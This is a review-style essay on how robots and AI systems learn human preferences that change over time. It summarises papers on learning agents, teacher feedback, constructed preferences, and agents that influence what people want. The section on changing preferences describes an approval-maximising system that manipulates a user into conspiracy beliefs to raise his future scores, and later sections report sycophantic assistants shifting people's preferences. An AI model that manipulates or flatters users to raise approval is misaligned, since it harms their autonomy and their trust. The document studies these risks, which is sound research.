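A person's behaviour can change even when their preferences don't. For example, someone with a new coffee machine may try every drink before settling on a favourite, so a robot that treats the early choices as expert demonstrations will misjudge what they like.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor that observes a person's choices but not how much they enjoy each one. The person's true reward is fixed, and they discover it by trying things. What the predictor can learn depends on how the person improves.

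The weaker assumption is that the person has *no regret*, which means that the average reward they lose by not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The predictor can then find good actions with a very simple rule, which is to assume that the person's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person loses at most $f(T)$ in total over $T$ choices, a predictor that follows this rule loses at most

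$$1 + f(T)$$

The 1 covers its first guess, and after that it repeats the person's mistakes one step late.

But the predictor can't recover the rest of the reward, just as watching the same detour repeatedly couldn't determine the laptop penalty. Someone who always orders coffee may like only coffee or like all drinks equally, so for some people the predictor's error about the full reward never shrinks. If the machine runs out of coffee, the predictor may then be wrong about whether they would want another drink.

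The stronger assumption is that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using their current estimate of each reward, and that these estimates approach the truth. Less-liked drinks then still appear sometimes, and how often they appear shows how much the person likes them. The predictor counts the choices and sets

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log p_t(a) + \text{constant}$$

where $p_t(a)$ is the share of past choices that went to option $a$.

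Suppose the person eventually chooses coffee 60% of the time, tea 30% and cocoa 10%, but picks the first 20 drinks at random. With $\beta = 1$, the true gap between coffee and tea is 0.69. The predictor's estimate is typically about 0.58 after 100 drinks and 0.68 after 1,000. The early random choices matter less as the total grows, so the average error tends to zero even if the predictor never discounts old choices.

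The guarantee requires the predictor to know $\beta$, and it applies only after the person has tried every option. It also weakens if the person chooses some options very rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, and they note that people may not learn as the Boltzmann model assumes. They leave open how much more a robot could learn by acting alongside the person instead of only watching.

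### Teachers who have lost track of the robot

Feedback can also shift because people's expectations of the robot change. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) suggests that when people score an agent as it learns, they reward it at first for trying and later expect results. In longer tasks, similar behaviour received inconsistent scores, although careless scoring could also cause this. A robot that inferred preferences directly from these scores might mistake its owner's higher standards for a change in what they like. Asking people to compare two recent clips partly avoids this problem, since they apply the higher standard to both.

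Teachers can also lose track of what the robot already knows. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) lets the teacher choose the comparisons. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair that rules out most of the remaining possibilities, whereas a robot that picks its own question gains at most one bit on average. But if several family members teach the robot to set the table, one may explain where the mug goes after another already has.

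The paper measures, in bits, how out of date a teacher's information is. Suppose one teacher thinks eight arrangements are still possible, but a second teacher has already reduced them to two. The first teacher's information is $\log_2(8/2) = 2$ bits out of date, so a comparison that seems to the first teacher to rule out six arrangements may rule out nothing new.

The proposed fix is for the robot to show the teacher a comparison of its own, such as a mug behind the plate marked as better than a mug in front of it. The robot keeps a model of what each teacher thinks the robot knows. From the comparisons that fit its own beliefs, it picks the one that would correct the most errors in that teacher's view of its knowledge. In this example, a comparison that ruled out the six outdated arrangements would bring the teacher fully up to date without using up a lesson.

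In simulations, four teachers took turns of two rounds each. The number of rounds needed to reach a set level of accuracy grew in proportion to the number of features. A robot that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature, and one whose teachers always knew its state needed 0.8. When the teachers lost track of its state, this rose to 1.1, and the robot's corrective statements brought it down to about 0.95. Statements that only summarised the robot's average belief didn't help in the larger problems.

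The same idea had a small effect with people. In the study, 101 participants took turns with a hidden simulated teacher to show a robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. The robot's final estimate was more accurate with corrective statements than with summaries or no statements (standardised effects of 0.24 and 0.30). But the improvement from the participants' own lessons alone was not significantly greater with corrective statements than with summaries.

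### Preferences that form during questioning

Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked for it, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that one already exists, even if it changes or the person is slow to discover it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this research. People judge the same medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Their preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or name a price. After making a choice, they often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand.

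Suppose the desk robot's owner is initially indifferent between two routes, and each time they pick one, its value to them rises by 0.5. Under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, they are equally likely to pick either route on the first question. If they keep picking the same route, the chance of picking it again is 62% on the second question, 73% on the third, and 82% on the fourth. After ten questions the owner may have a strong preference, and the robot will have measured it fairly well, but it would be wrong to infer that the owner preferred this route before the questions began.

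*Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "construction" differently, to mean that an analyst builds a model of somebody's preferences from a limited number of pairwise comparisons. The method updates a belief about those preferences by Bayes' rule after each answer, and searches through possible sequences of questions and answers to find the next question that should reduce uncertainty most in the long run. It assumes that the person's preference exists beforehand and isn't changed by the questions, and that the answers are independent given that preference. It therefore doesn't cover the owner who comes to like whichever route they picked first.

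A formal model of that owner has to let a question change the state it measures. Kanwal and Tran cite some models that use the mathematics of quantum theory. In a simple version, the person's state is an arrow, each question has two perpendicular directions that stand for its answers, and answering turns the arrow to the chosen direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle the arrow has to turn. If the arrow already points at "yes" for question A, the person will certainly say yes. But if the robot first asks question B, whose directions lie at 45 degrees to A's, either answer to B leaves the arrow 45 degrees from A's "yes", and the probability of "yes" to A falls to 50%.

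Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of separate answers, which gives the same result in any order, so their method can't represent an effect of question order. A designer could look for this effect by asking different people the same questions in different orders.

### Preferences that the agent changes

An agent may also have a reason to change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's preference to the things an action can affect. Their model, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, gives the probability

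$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ the agent's action and $\theta_t$ everything about the person that affects how they judge it. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, so the same action can be good by one and bad by another.

In the paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first showing −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing +100. If the system adds up the scores as Bob gives them, influencing him is worthwhile whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Maximizing the total can therefore lead the system to manipulate Bob without a separate goal of doing so, because changing his opinions raises his future scores.

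The designer could count other evaluations instead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities, and find a serious problem with each:

| What the agent maximises | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | It rewards making people easier to please |
| Their judgement at the end | Their earlier objections don't count |
| Their judgement at the start | They can't change their mind |
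| The judgements they would have had without the agent | It gives no credit for helping them improve on those judgements |
| Their judgement at each moment, with no influence allowed | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their judgement of the next step only | Some influence works in a single step |
| One judgement that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Only policies that every possible version of the person prefers to inaction | Inaction may be the only such policy |

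Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. It removes slow forms of influence, but a system that optimizes only for the next click will show clickbait, even if this loses the user's trust later. Retraining on the person's latest preferences may not help either, since a conspiracy theorist will sincerely ask for more conspiracy content.

The model defines influence by comparison with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This definition covers good teaching as well as manipulation. The equations would be the same if the system had persuaded Bob to take up exercise, so the mathematics alone isn't enough to determine which influence is acceptable.

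Later work has mostly broadened the problem. Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should govern how preferences develop, for example by checking that people endorse the changes on reflection. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to whole populations, whose norms also change.

There is now evidence that AI systems change some preferences. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 people took part in a three-week study. Some discussed personal matters every other day with an assistant that affirmed their views, and others with a neutral one. At the end, the first group's preference for asking friends and family rather than the assistant was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale, a small effect (standardised size 0.19).

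In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them to one at random. Five minutes with an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

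These studies measure whom people want to talk to. They don't show that a robot changes how its owner wants coffee delivered, and they don't give a general rate at which AI systems change preferences.

### Whether more interactions are better

More answers help a robot notice that a preference has changed, but not who caused the change. If the robot caused it, asking Bob every week will give it increasingly accurate evidence of a preference it created. Discarding old answers makes this worse, because they may be the only record of what he wanted before. A robot that gives old answers less weight in its predictions should therefore still keep them, with dates, so that Bob or somebody else can look back at them.

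The number of interactions is also a poor measure of the risk. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the shift appeared early and persisted. In the 28-day study by Shi and colleagues, it depended on what people talked about. One emotional conversation may shift preferences more than a hundred questions about bins, although each question is still a small opportunity to steer the answer.

Both teams could attribute changes to the AI because they assigned people to different partners at random. A household robot has one owner and no comparison group. If the owner stops minding slow deliveries after a year of detours, there is no way to tell whether the owner would have become more patient anyway.

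A system's incentive to change preferences matters as well as its opportunity to do so. A robot whose planner treats the owner's preferred bin as fixed has no incentive to change that preference, so it can ask again at little risk. Frequent feedback needs more care when an assistant learns over long conversations to maximise approval. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of assistant, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the one that affirmed their views.
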